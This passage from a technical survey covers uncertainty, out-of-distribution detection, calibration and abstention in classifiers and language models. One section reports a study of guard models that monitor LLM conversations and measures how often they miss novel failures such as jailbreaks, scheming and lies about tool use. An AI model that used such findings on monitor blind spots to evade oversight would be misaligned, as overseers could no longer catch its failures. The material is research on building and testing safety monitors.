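0.95q + 0.5(1 − q)

This is 90.5% if q is 0.9 and 72.5% if q is 0.5. The argument from lack of evidence amounts to setting q to zero for every unfamiliar input. It seems more reasonable to let q depend on the kind of unfamiliarity. For a model trained on X-rays of adults, q might stay close to 1 for a darker image but fall a great deal for an X-ray of a newborn. How different an image looks is a poor guide to q unless the difference involves something the rule depends on.

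### What OOD detectors measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the source distribution. Many detectors use a classifier trained for another purpose. Some check whether the classifier's confidence, or a similar number computed from its outputs, is low. Others check whether the input's features, the classifier's internal numbers just before the final layer, are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check can reliably establish where an input came from.

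A classifier's features can fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones because it learns only what helps it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used the distance between features to separate photos of dogs from the three familiar classes, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features.

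Larger networks have richer features, but even these don't fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained directly on the features of both kinds of image still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new kinds of objects. This was with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, and a real detector can't be trained on the unfamiliar images it will face. Knowing which features to use is also a problem. In four smaller networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

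Detectors that use low confidence to flag unfamiliar images fail in two ways. They wrongly flag familiar but ambiguous images, such as ImageNet photos that show several objects and could have several correct labels. The AUROC for separating these photos from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. They also miss unfamiliar images that the classifier labels confidently. For example, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

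Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. For the largest network, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was lower, at between 45% and 56%.

These results show that confidence is a poor detector of novelty, though it could still be a good guide to errors. Low confidence is correct for a photo with several possible labels. High confidence in calling a dog a truck fails both to detect novelty and to flag an error, since no available label is right. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges how two sentences relate. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted at least 95% of examples built from image captions. The task and possible labels are the same for both sets, so whether the model should stay confident on the captions depends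 on how accurately it judges them.

Li and colleagues accept part of this point. They advise developers to decide whether a model should handle unfamiliar inputs well or flag them, because the two aims can conflict. A network that works equally well on images from several hospitals does so partly by ignoring the differences between them, which makes its outputs poorly suited to detecting those differences.

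### Training a model to doubt

Developers can also train a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all labels on examples of unfamiliar inputs, a method known as outlier exposure. When Li and colleagues applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of new kinds of images on most test sets but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar kinds. The network had learned to assign low confidence to inputs that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

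Another option is to add an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The choice of examples is therefore crucial. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method of this kind can separate known from unknown inputs if the examples resemble the unknown inputs the model will meet later. The examples can even include familiar inputs, because the ordinary training loss pulls confidence on those back up, though only partway. If there are two possible labels, and an input whose label is certain is equally common in the training data and the examples, then with the paper's usual weighting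 the combined loss is lowest at 83% confidence, compared with 50% for an unknown input. A cut-off between the two works well, but 83% is too low as a probability for a label that is certain.

Choi and colleagues detect new classes using unlabelled target data that include those classes. To predict mistakes, they instead use held-out source examples that the model got wrong, including any that look familiar. The second method lowers confidence where the model tends to fail, which is closer to the purpose of confidence.

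### Novelty as a separate alarm

A novelty signal can be useful without changing the model's confidence. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* using guard models, which read conversations with a language model and flag unsafe ones. They trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset so they could be sure which kinds of failure were new to the models. The seven test sets included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), extreme flattery, scheming and lies about using software tools.

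They added two novelty detectors to the guard model. One measured how far a conversation's internal representation was from those of safe training conversations. The other measured how surprising the text was to a language model trained on safe conversations. The combined score was

guard score + λ · novelty score

The researchers made λ as large as they could without missing more unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, and set the cut-off to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the guard alone caught 31.3% of the new failures, averaged over the seven test sets, and the combination caught 39.2%. (Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which also include unsafe conversations of the familiar kind.) Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. For insecure code and one type of lie about tools,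 the combination still caught less than 1%.

Harmless conversations translated into Swahili were absent from the training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard combined with a novelty detector flagged 97.8%. The guard handles these novel inputs correctly, but a novelty detector can't distinguish them from novel inputs that the guard gets wrong.

Developers can correct such false alarms once they know about them. Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance-based detector's data. Together, the detector and the guard then flagged 7.6% of the Swahili test set, down from 98.4%, with no change in average recall on unsafe conversations. Another option was to use only the detector for surprising text, which caught 36.3% of new failures and flagged 10.9% of Swahili conversations.

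The results support using novelty to choose which cases a person should review, but not to estimate the probability of error. Such estimates would have been wrong for nearly all of the Swahili conversations.

### Bayesian models far from the data

A Bayesian neural network seems to offer a more principled solution. It keeps a probability distribution over many sets of weights, rather than a single set, and averages their predictions. Disagreement among the predictions is called epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce it, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the label. The hope is that the sets of weights will agree near the training data, where they all have to fit the same labels, and disagree elsewhere.

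D'Angelo and Henning show that Bayes' rule does not guarantee lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In their thought experiment, a model has only two hypotheses, which make different predictions everywhere. Data from a small region are enough to rule one out, and the model then becomes certain of its predictions for every input, however far from that region.

Suppose a model is trained only on patients under 70 and starts with two hypotheses: a shadow means pneumonia at every age, or a shadow means no pneumonia at every age. The training data soon rule out the second, so the model becomes certain about patients over 70 too. Now add a third hypothesis, that a shadow means pneumonia in patients under 70 but no pneumonia in older ones. The first and third hypotheses fit the training data equally well, so no number of younger patients can change their relative probabilities. The model's confidence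 about older patients therefore depends only on its prior. If the first hypothesis was initially 4.5 times as likely as the third, the model will be 82% confident that an older patient with a shadow has pneumonia, and if the two were equally likely, it will be 50% confident.

For a neural network, the prior over functions comes from its architecture and from the initial distribution of its weights. D'Angelo and Henning study it through Gaussian processes, for which they can compute Bayesian uncertainty exactly. A Gaussian process uses a function called a kernel to specify how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. If the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and k for two inputs a distance d apart, an exact observation at one reduces the variance at the other from 1 to

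1 − k²

A popular kernel is k = exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance from the data and l sets the scale. The remaining variance is then 0.22 at d = l/2, 0.63 at d = l and 0.98 at d = 2l, so uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as people hope. With a kernel for a repeating curve, k returns to 1 after every full period, so the variance at those points is zero however far they are from the data.

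Very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes, and D'Angelo and Henning examined the kernel for networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative internal signals with zero. In this kernel, the initial uncertainty differs from input to input, and the relation between two outputs does not appear to depend simply on the distance between their inputs. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the uncertainty did not follow the data well. In another test, a familiar handwritten digit could get a much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning computed these uncertainties exactly, so approximation errors can't explain the results. Networks with a different internal function, such as a cosine, did become uncertain away from simple data. So the problem lies in particular priors, and a developer can sometimes choose a better one, at the risk of losing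 a rule that would have carried over to unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues also object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian final layer on top of a fixed network got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. The objection applies to models whose weights the data eventually determine, such as that layer, but not to the three hypotheses about shadows, because data from younger patients can't establish what a shadow means in older ones, however many patients are added.

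Ensembles, which approximate Bayesian averaging, face the same difficulty if their networks all learn the same rule. Feng and colleagues found that an ensemble of five guard models caught 29.5% of new failures on average, slightly fewer than the 31.3% caught by a single model. The five models' scores were highly correlated.

### Why ReLU networks can stay certain far away

Ordinary ReLU networks can even become more confident with distance. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the log-odds between two answers change at a constant rate. For example, they might be

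log-odds = 0.5d − 1

where d is the distance. Confidence is then 73% at a distance of 4, 98% at 10 and 99.99% at 20. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every starting input, confidence in one of the classes approaches 100%, under a weak condition on the weights. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because the reduced log-odds continue to grow.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the argument to inputs in which only one feature becomes extreme, and to ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods. Far enough from the data, each network in an ensemble gives one answer a probability near 100%. If three of five networks predict "pneumonia" and two predict "no pneumonia", the average probability of pneumonia stays near 60% as the input moves further away. If all five predict "pneumonia", it stays near 100%. The ensemble's uncertainty then depends on how many networks give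 each answer and no longer changes with distance. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common measures of uncertainty level off in this way.

The proof assumes that every output keeps responding to the extreme feature. This assumption can fail if a boundary between two answers runs parallel to that feature's axis. In experiments on a toy dataset, confidence kept changing near some of the boundaries. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result holds for discrete features, such as blood type, or for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many language models use.

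These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. Kang and colleagues, who found that networks often drift towards a cautious constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, mostly tested different pictures with pixel values in the usual range, and their mathematical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size. The results seem to contradict each other because "far away" means something different in each. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded.

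Both can happen if the signal from the input, which adds to the bias in the log-odds, depends on two things:

log-odds = size of input × match with learned patterns + bias

In the earlier example, an unfamiliar X-ray with a quarter of the usual signal got a cautious score of 0.48 instead of 0.9. If the same input were ten times as large, its score would be 0.999. Pixel brightness has a maximum, which limits how far an X-ray can be scaled up, but a number in a patient's record can go far beyond its usual range. For example, blood glucose is about 18 times as large in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre, so a change of units could push that feature far outside its training range. The theorems describe only what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't establish whether a factor of 18 is enough to make a particular network certain.

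This certainty is a property of common designs, and developers can avoid it. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose signals fade with distance from the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes. For bounded inputs such as images, they reduced confidence by training ordinary networks to make low-confidence predictions on noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class can prevent arbitrarily high confidence, because far from the data its probability outweighs those of the original classes. For the glucose value, a hospital could simply check whether each number falls within the range in the training data.

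## Confidence of language models on unfamiliar questions

Researchers use several measures of a language model's confidence because, unlike a classifier, it writes text, and the right answer to a question can be worded in many ways. These measures often give different confidence levels for the same answer.

The three criteria still apply, except that the chance floor has to refer to AUROC_f, because an open question has no positive and negative cases for a model to rank. This floor means that right answers should not tend to get lower confidence than wrong ones.

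### Four measures of confidence

A language model's token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. With longer answers, the probability also depends on the wording. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.4, its confidence in Paris is at least 0.9, although neither answer has a probability above 0.5.

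Further training can make token probabilities less reliable. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image classifiers and a language model that they fine-tuned on school science questions. All three models were best calibrated early in training. Later training raised accuracy only slightly and increased calibration error.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers mean the same thing, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time has an agreement of 1.0.

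A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is possible even with commercial models whose internal calculations are secret. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may reflect habits of writing more than the chance that the answer is right.

Researchers can train a probe on a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be right, much as others have trained probes to detect deception.

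### What counts as an unfamiliar question

Most developers of leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a given question or a close copy. Researchers therefore use substitutes for a known shift. They test a model on a subject absent from a later stage of training whose data they know, on much harder questions, on questions they wrote themselves and kept private, or on questions without a settled answer.

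These substitutes are imperfect. A trivia question can be absent from the stage of training that taught a model to state its confidence, but still be familiar from web pages the model saw earlier. A hard question, such as a very long multiplication, may be of an entirely familiar kind. A test on a single set of questions can't show whether confidence tracks accuracy, because that requires comparing two sets.

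### Trained on mathematics, tested on other subjects

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with models that reason at length before they answer. They point out that confidence means something different before and after the reasoning. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, its confidence before an attempt should be 0.6. Afterward, its confidence should be higher if the attempt succeeded and lower if it failed, to the extent that the model can tell.

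Their method, also called CALIBER, asks for both numbers and trains them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that earn more reward. For a stated confidence p, the reward is

1 − (p − t)²

For the first number, the target t is the share of attempts that were right. For the second, t is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, a model that states 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while one that states 1 scores 0.70, so the model scores highest by reporting its confidence honestly. The model also gets a reward for right answers, since otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

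Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the models on new mathematics problems and three other sets: GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (1,000 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods under the same training. The table shows some of the results for the larger model, with ECE first in each cell and AUROC_f second.

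| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 / 0.53 | 0.400 / 0.50 | 0.418 / 0.51 | 0.942 / 0.51 |
| CoCA-lite (confidence before reasoning only) | 0.023 / 0.51 | 0.190 / 0.57 | 0.183 / 0.50 | 0.756 / 0.49 |
| DCPO-lite (confidence after answering only) | 0.027 / 0.81 | 0.100 / 0.70 | 0.119 / 0.84 | 0.374 / 0.60 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.80 | 0.025 / 0.73 | 0.111 / 0.86 | 0.399 / 0.67 |
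| Accuracy with CALIBER | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |

On mathematics, CoCA-lite and CALIBER have almost the same ECE, but CoCA-lite's confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues suspect that it gives nearly every answer the same number. The results on the other subjects support this, since CoCA-lite's accuracy, ECE and Brier score on all three sets are almost exactly those of a model that states 80% confidence every time. Such a constant predictor is well calibrated as long as accuracy stays near 80%, but it is far too confident on SimpleQA, where accuracy is 5%. CoCA-lite's AUROC_f there is 0.487, too close to 0.5 to count as a reversal.

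The model rewarded only for right answers is a more extreme case. Its figures are consistent with about 99% confidence on all four sets, so it fails confidence tracking almost completely.

Finlay and colleagues don't report average confidence in their main results, but the ECE limits what it could be, because the average gap over all bins can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. With CALIBER, average confidence was therefore between 80% and 84% on mathematics and between 55% and 61% on GPQA. It fell by at least 19 points while accuracy fell by 24, which is close to the strict form of confidence tracking. On SimpleQA, average confidence was still between 35% and 45%, although only 5% of answers were right. The fall from mathematics is large enough to satisfy the weak form, but a user who believed the stated confidence would still expect about eight times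 as many right answers as the model gave.

Better calibration did not always improve failure detection. On GPQA, CALIBER lowered the smaller model's confidence and reduced its ECE from 0.419 to 0.093. But AUROC_f, which measures how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones, barely changed, going from 0.58 to 0.59.

To test whether the two targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, training the first number on single answers and the second on the group. On mathematics, the smaller model did about as well as before. On the three new subjects, the swap raised ECE for both models, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the group target trains a model to recognise difficult subjects and formats before it follows one line of reasoning, but they have not tested this directly.

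### Signals with the same ECE and different information

CALIBER deals only with stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with probes and with agreement among ten answers. They preregistered their hypotheses and tested five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. Across all test questions, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for probes and 0.043 for agreement, and the differences were within the margin of error.

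These averages covered different questions for each signal, so the table uses only the 842 questions for which all three signals were available. The models answered 28% of these correctly. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards informative predictions, distinguishes the signals much better than ECE does. The last row shows a constant predictor for comparison.

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
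|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Agreement had the best Brier score despite having the worst ECE, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. The signal with the lowest ECE was the least informative, so ECE alone would have been a poor basis for a developer's choice of signal.

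The stated confidence also had a low ECE in large part because the researchers had rescaled it separately for each model and type of question. Before rescaling, when the models had to give a number from 0 to 100, 87% of their responses were 90 or more. The study therefore shows how informative the signals are when labelled questions from the target distribution are available. It does not test whether calibration survives a shift, or whether confidence would fall with accuracy without rescaling.

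Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They used three formats: a number, a choice of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and a game in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and passing earned nothing. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between the formats, but the correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the game, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. In those cases, at least one of the two responses must misrepresent the model's chance of being right.

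Probes have a different weakness, which is that they may recognise types of question that tend to be difficult, and this may not help on a new subject. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to a repeated question would disagree. Probes in the early layers could do this for factual questions, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier that only counted the words in the question did at least as well.

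In a larger benchmark, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers, with their reasoning, from six models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on ten datasets and tested them on six new ones in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. For example, an estimator might be trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another.

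A small language model that read the whole reasoning text had the best AUROC_f, 0.672. A version that also accounted for how the text divides into steps had the best ECE, 0.148. Stated confidence did worse on both measures, with an AUROC_f of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279. Estimators based on activations scored in between, and elaborate designs did no better than simple ones.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. It looks small in their best results, where the version with the best ECE had an AUROC_f of 0.670, only 0.002 below the top. The more important finding may be that every method was mediocre. All the averages were above chance, but even the best method ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. The researchers left out agreement because generating long answers repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so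 the benchmark can't confirm its advantage. Their main results also don't compare average confidence on the training and test datasets, which confidence tracking would require.

### Leading models on very hard questions

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models give a confidence with each answer, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. When the exam came out, the models were right less than 10% of the time and their calibration errors exceeded 80 percentage points. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In September 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but one had an error of 20 and the other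 an error of 51.

These errors are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a question could enter the exam only if several leading models of the time failed it, which guaranteed those models low accuracy whatever their confidence, just as choosing photos that a classifier gets wrong guarantees it low accuracy. Second, some of the exam's own answers were wrong, so a model that confidently gave the right answer was marked wrong and looked overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of these mistakes in February. On the revised questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 20% to 50% and its calibration error fell from 59 to 27. On the whole exam, its calibration error fell only from 40 to 32, so most of the overconfidence was real. The leaderboard gives neither AUROC_f nor a comparison with easier questions, so it measures neither discrimination nor confidence tracking.

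ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published results for 15 models in July. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private. Some required precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. With four options, a model that guessed at random and stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.188. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. So a model can be new and still badly calibrated. The study's headline results don't separate the Brier score into calibration and discrimination.

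*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) compared models' confidence and accuracy on questions with "clean" and "buried" evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98% on both kinds of question, but 83% were right on the clean questions and 81% on the buried ones. Because their accuracy barely changed, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the model's confidence would drop if its accuracy fell sharply. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean questions and mildly overconfident on the buried ones.

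In November 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues published *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which reports a test on open conjectures in the mathematical field of geometric analysis. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks on them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model settled nine of these, all with computer-checked proofs.

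| Stated probability | Problems | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is impressive, but its probabilities implied about 54. Its average probability was 62%, while the share actually settled was 10%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time, and much worse than the 0.09 for always stating 10%.

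The ranking was more useful. AUROC_f was 0.714, and the 17 problems given a probability of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17. However, with only nine successes, chance gives AUROC_f a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.714 is only about two standard deviations above 0.5. Some of the solved problems were also closely related and were solved by the same argument, which further weakens the evidence.

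The model probably looks more overconfident than it is, because it chose problems that it rated above 50%. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, such a list will contain more of those that are too high. A list drawn up by someone else would avoid this and would also show whether the model ever gives low probabilities. Khaitan and colleagues did not test the same model on easier problems, so confidence tracking remains unmeasured here too.

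### What to answer when no answer is correct

Three of the 100 conjectures turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, yet the model had given each at least a 50% chance of being resolved. How an ideal model should handle such questions depends on why an answer is missing.

ConfidenceBench includes 50 questions that have a right answer the model has no way to find out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Calibration still applies because someone can check the answers. With four options and no information, the right confidence is 25%. The better models stated about 25% but were right much more often, so they were underconfident. They may have had useful background knowledge, such as which colours are common for kiosks, that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

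If all the available answers are wrong, calibration requires zero confidence in each of them. A classifier whose probabilities must add up to 1 can't do this, but a language model can state 0% or write that none of the options is right. When it isn't sure whether the question has a right answer, it can multiply two probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that a right answer exists, and the model would be 80% sure of its choice in that case, its confidence should be 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

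Claims about values are harder because people have no agreed way to mark them right or wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines such claims. It studies methods for getting a language model to judge whether statements are true when people can't supply reliable labels. Some of these methods learn from easy questions with known answers, while others use no labels and look for judgements that are consistent with one another.

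The researchers mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge both. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims. To measure this, they calculated the share of the variance in an equal mixture of the two sets of scores that came from the mathematics. If all political claims got the same intermediate score, the share would be close to 100%. If mathematics scores lay one unit either side of a midpoint and political scores lay 0.8 units either side of it, the share would be 61%.

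On a dataset that mixed mathematics with political claims, every method without full supervision scored below 60%, although some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026) reports that the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics. One method classified all the liberal answers as correct. Some of the methods without any labels did very badly for another reason: they had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Mixing such different kinds of text made that mistake easy, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset is unrealistic.

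By the three criteria, the better methods score above chance on mathematics, but their confidence doesn't fall where it should. The study did not measure calibration, and it can't be measured on the political claims because there is no share of correct answers to compare with the scores.

The intermediate score that Canavan and colleagues ask for on claims that depend on values is reasonable when a method can output only one number between false and true. It favors neither the claim nor its opposite. But 0.5 is also the right score for the claim that a fair coin will land heads, which a single toss would settle. A reader who sees only the number can't tell whether the claim depends on values or is just uncertain. A language model can remove the ambiguity by writing that the claim depends on values and giving probabilities only for the factual questions it rests on.

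## Abstaining, deferring and asking for help

A model that is unsure of an answer can withhold it, pass the case to a person, or ask for help before it acts. This prevents mistakes only if the model's confidence, or some other signal, distinguishes them from correct answers. Even then, someone else has to do the work or the case goes unanswered.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

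p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, hence the 80% threshold mentioned earlier. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with working out the best rules of this kind.

The threshold changes if abstaining scores something other than zero. Suppose a radiologist takes the cases the model doesn't answer and is right 95% of the time, with a half-point penalty for each case referred. Deferring then earns 0.95 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.25 points on average, so the model should answer only when it is more than 85% sure. If abstaining instead leaves a patient untreated and loses a full point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 60% sure.

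This all assumes that confidence equals the probability of being right. The table shows 80 answers from a pneumonia model, 20 at each of four confidence levels. The model is calibrated at the source hospital and overconfident at a new one.

| Confidence | Right at the source | Right at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 0.85 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.75 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
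| 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the model gives the 40 answers in the top two rows. At the source, 4 of them (10%) are wrong and the model earns 20 points. At the new hospital, 9 (22.5%) are wrong and it loses 5 points, so it would do better to say nothing at all. Recalibration would lower the confidence in the second row to 0.7. The model would then answer only the top row and earn 5 points. (An underconfident model has the opposite problem, since it withholds answers that are worth giving.)

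Now suppose the new hospital has enough staff to check 60 of the 80 cases and lets the model handle the 20 it is most confident about. These would be the same 20 cases whether the model's stated confidence in them was 0.95 or 0.55, so choosing them requires only a good ranking. But a ranking can't show whether the model is accurate enough on those 20, because at a hospital where it performs worse, even its most confident answers might be right only 70% of the time.

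Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The chat models' probabilities were poorly calibrated at every level of ability, but they still helped to predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models. A developer could use these probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but couldn't rely on a threshold such as 0.8 without testing it.

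### Selective classification under shift

A selective classifier is a model that may abstain. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If a model with overall accuracy a answers a share c of cases, its ideal selective accuracy is 100% if c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. At the new hospital, the pneumonia model is right in 53 of 80 cases, or 66%. With an ideal ranking, it could answer a quarter of the cases without a mistake, but its actual accuracy at that coverage is 85%.

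Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to uncertain labels, models that are too simple, confidence scores that rank answers badly, small samples, and other causes, including distribution shift. In their experiments, temperature scaling did little to close the gap because it rarely changes how the answers are ranked. Scores that used richer information about each input closed more of it.

Abstaining on the less confident answers does harm if the more confident ones are right less often. In the earlier example of a hundred such answers, withholding the less confident half raises the error rate from 25% to 40%.

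A developer can use labelled cases to choose a threshold with a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a binomial confidence interval to limit the error rate among the answers given. For example, 4 errors in 40 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 21% at the usual 95% level, while 40 errors in 400 answers lower that limit to 13%. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a new hospital needs its own labelled cases.

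A confidence threshold that worked before a shift can fail after it, even if the model's less confident answers are still more likely to be wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos, then cut the number of frames to a third. Abstaining on the least confident answers still reduced errors, but the model's confidence changed only modestly. A fixed threshold would therefore have accepted nearly as many answers as before, even though the model saw far fewer frames. The paper also cites Liang and colleagues (2024), who made abstention more reliable under shift by combining a model's outputs with each input's distance from the training data.

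### Making abstention the default

Many networks drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, and Kang and colleagues used this to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible action, with the same rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and had it choose the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these values and the network abstained more often.

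They compared this reward predictor with an ordinary classifier on four image datasets. Both did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. It also came fairly close to the performance of an ideal policy whose confidence they had calibrated with labels from the target distribution.

The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline, though, because it had no option to abstain. Its probabilities also drift, towards 10% for each class, so a threshold of 0.8 would have made it abstain on very noisy images too. Kang and colleagues use their method to show that the training objective determines what a network defaults to, and don't present it as the best available.

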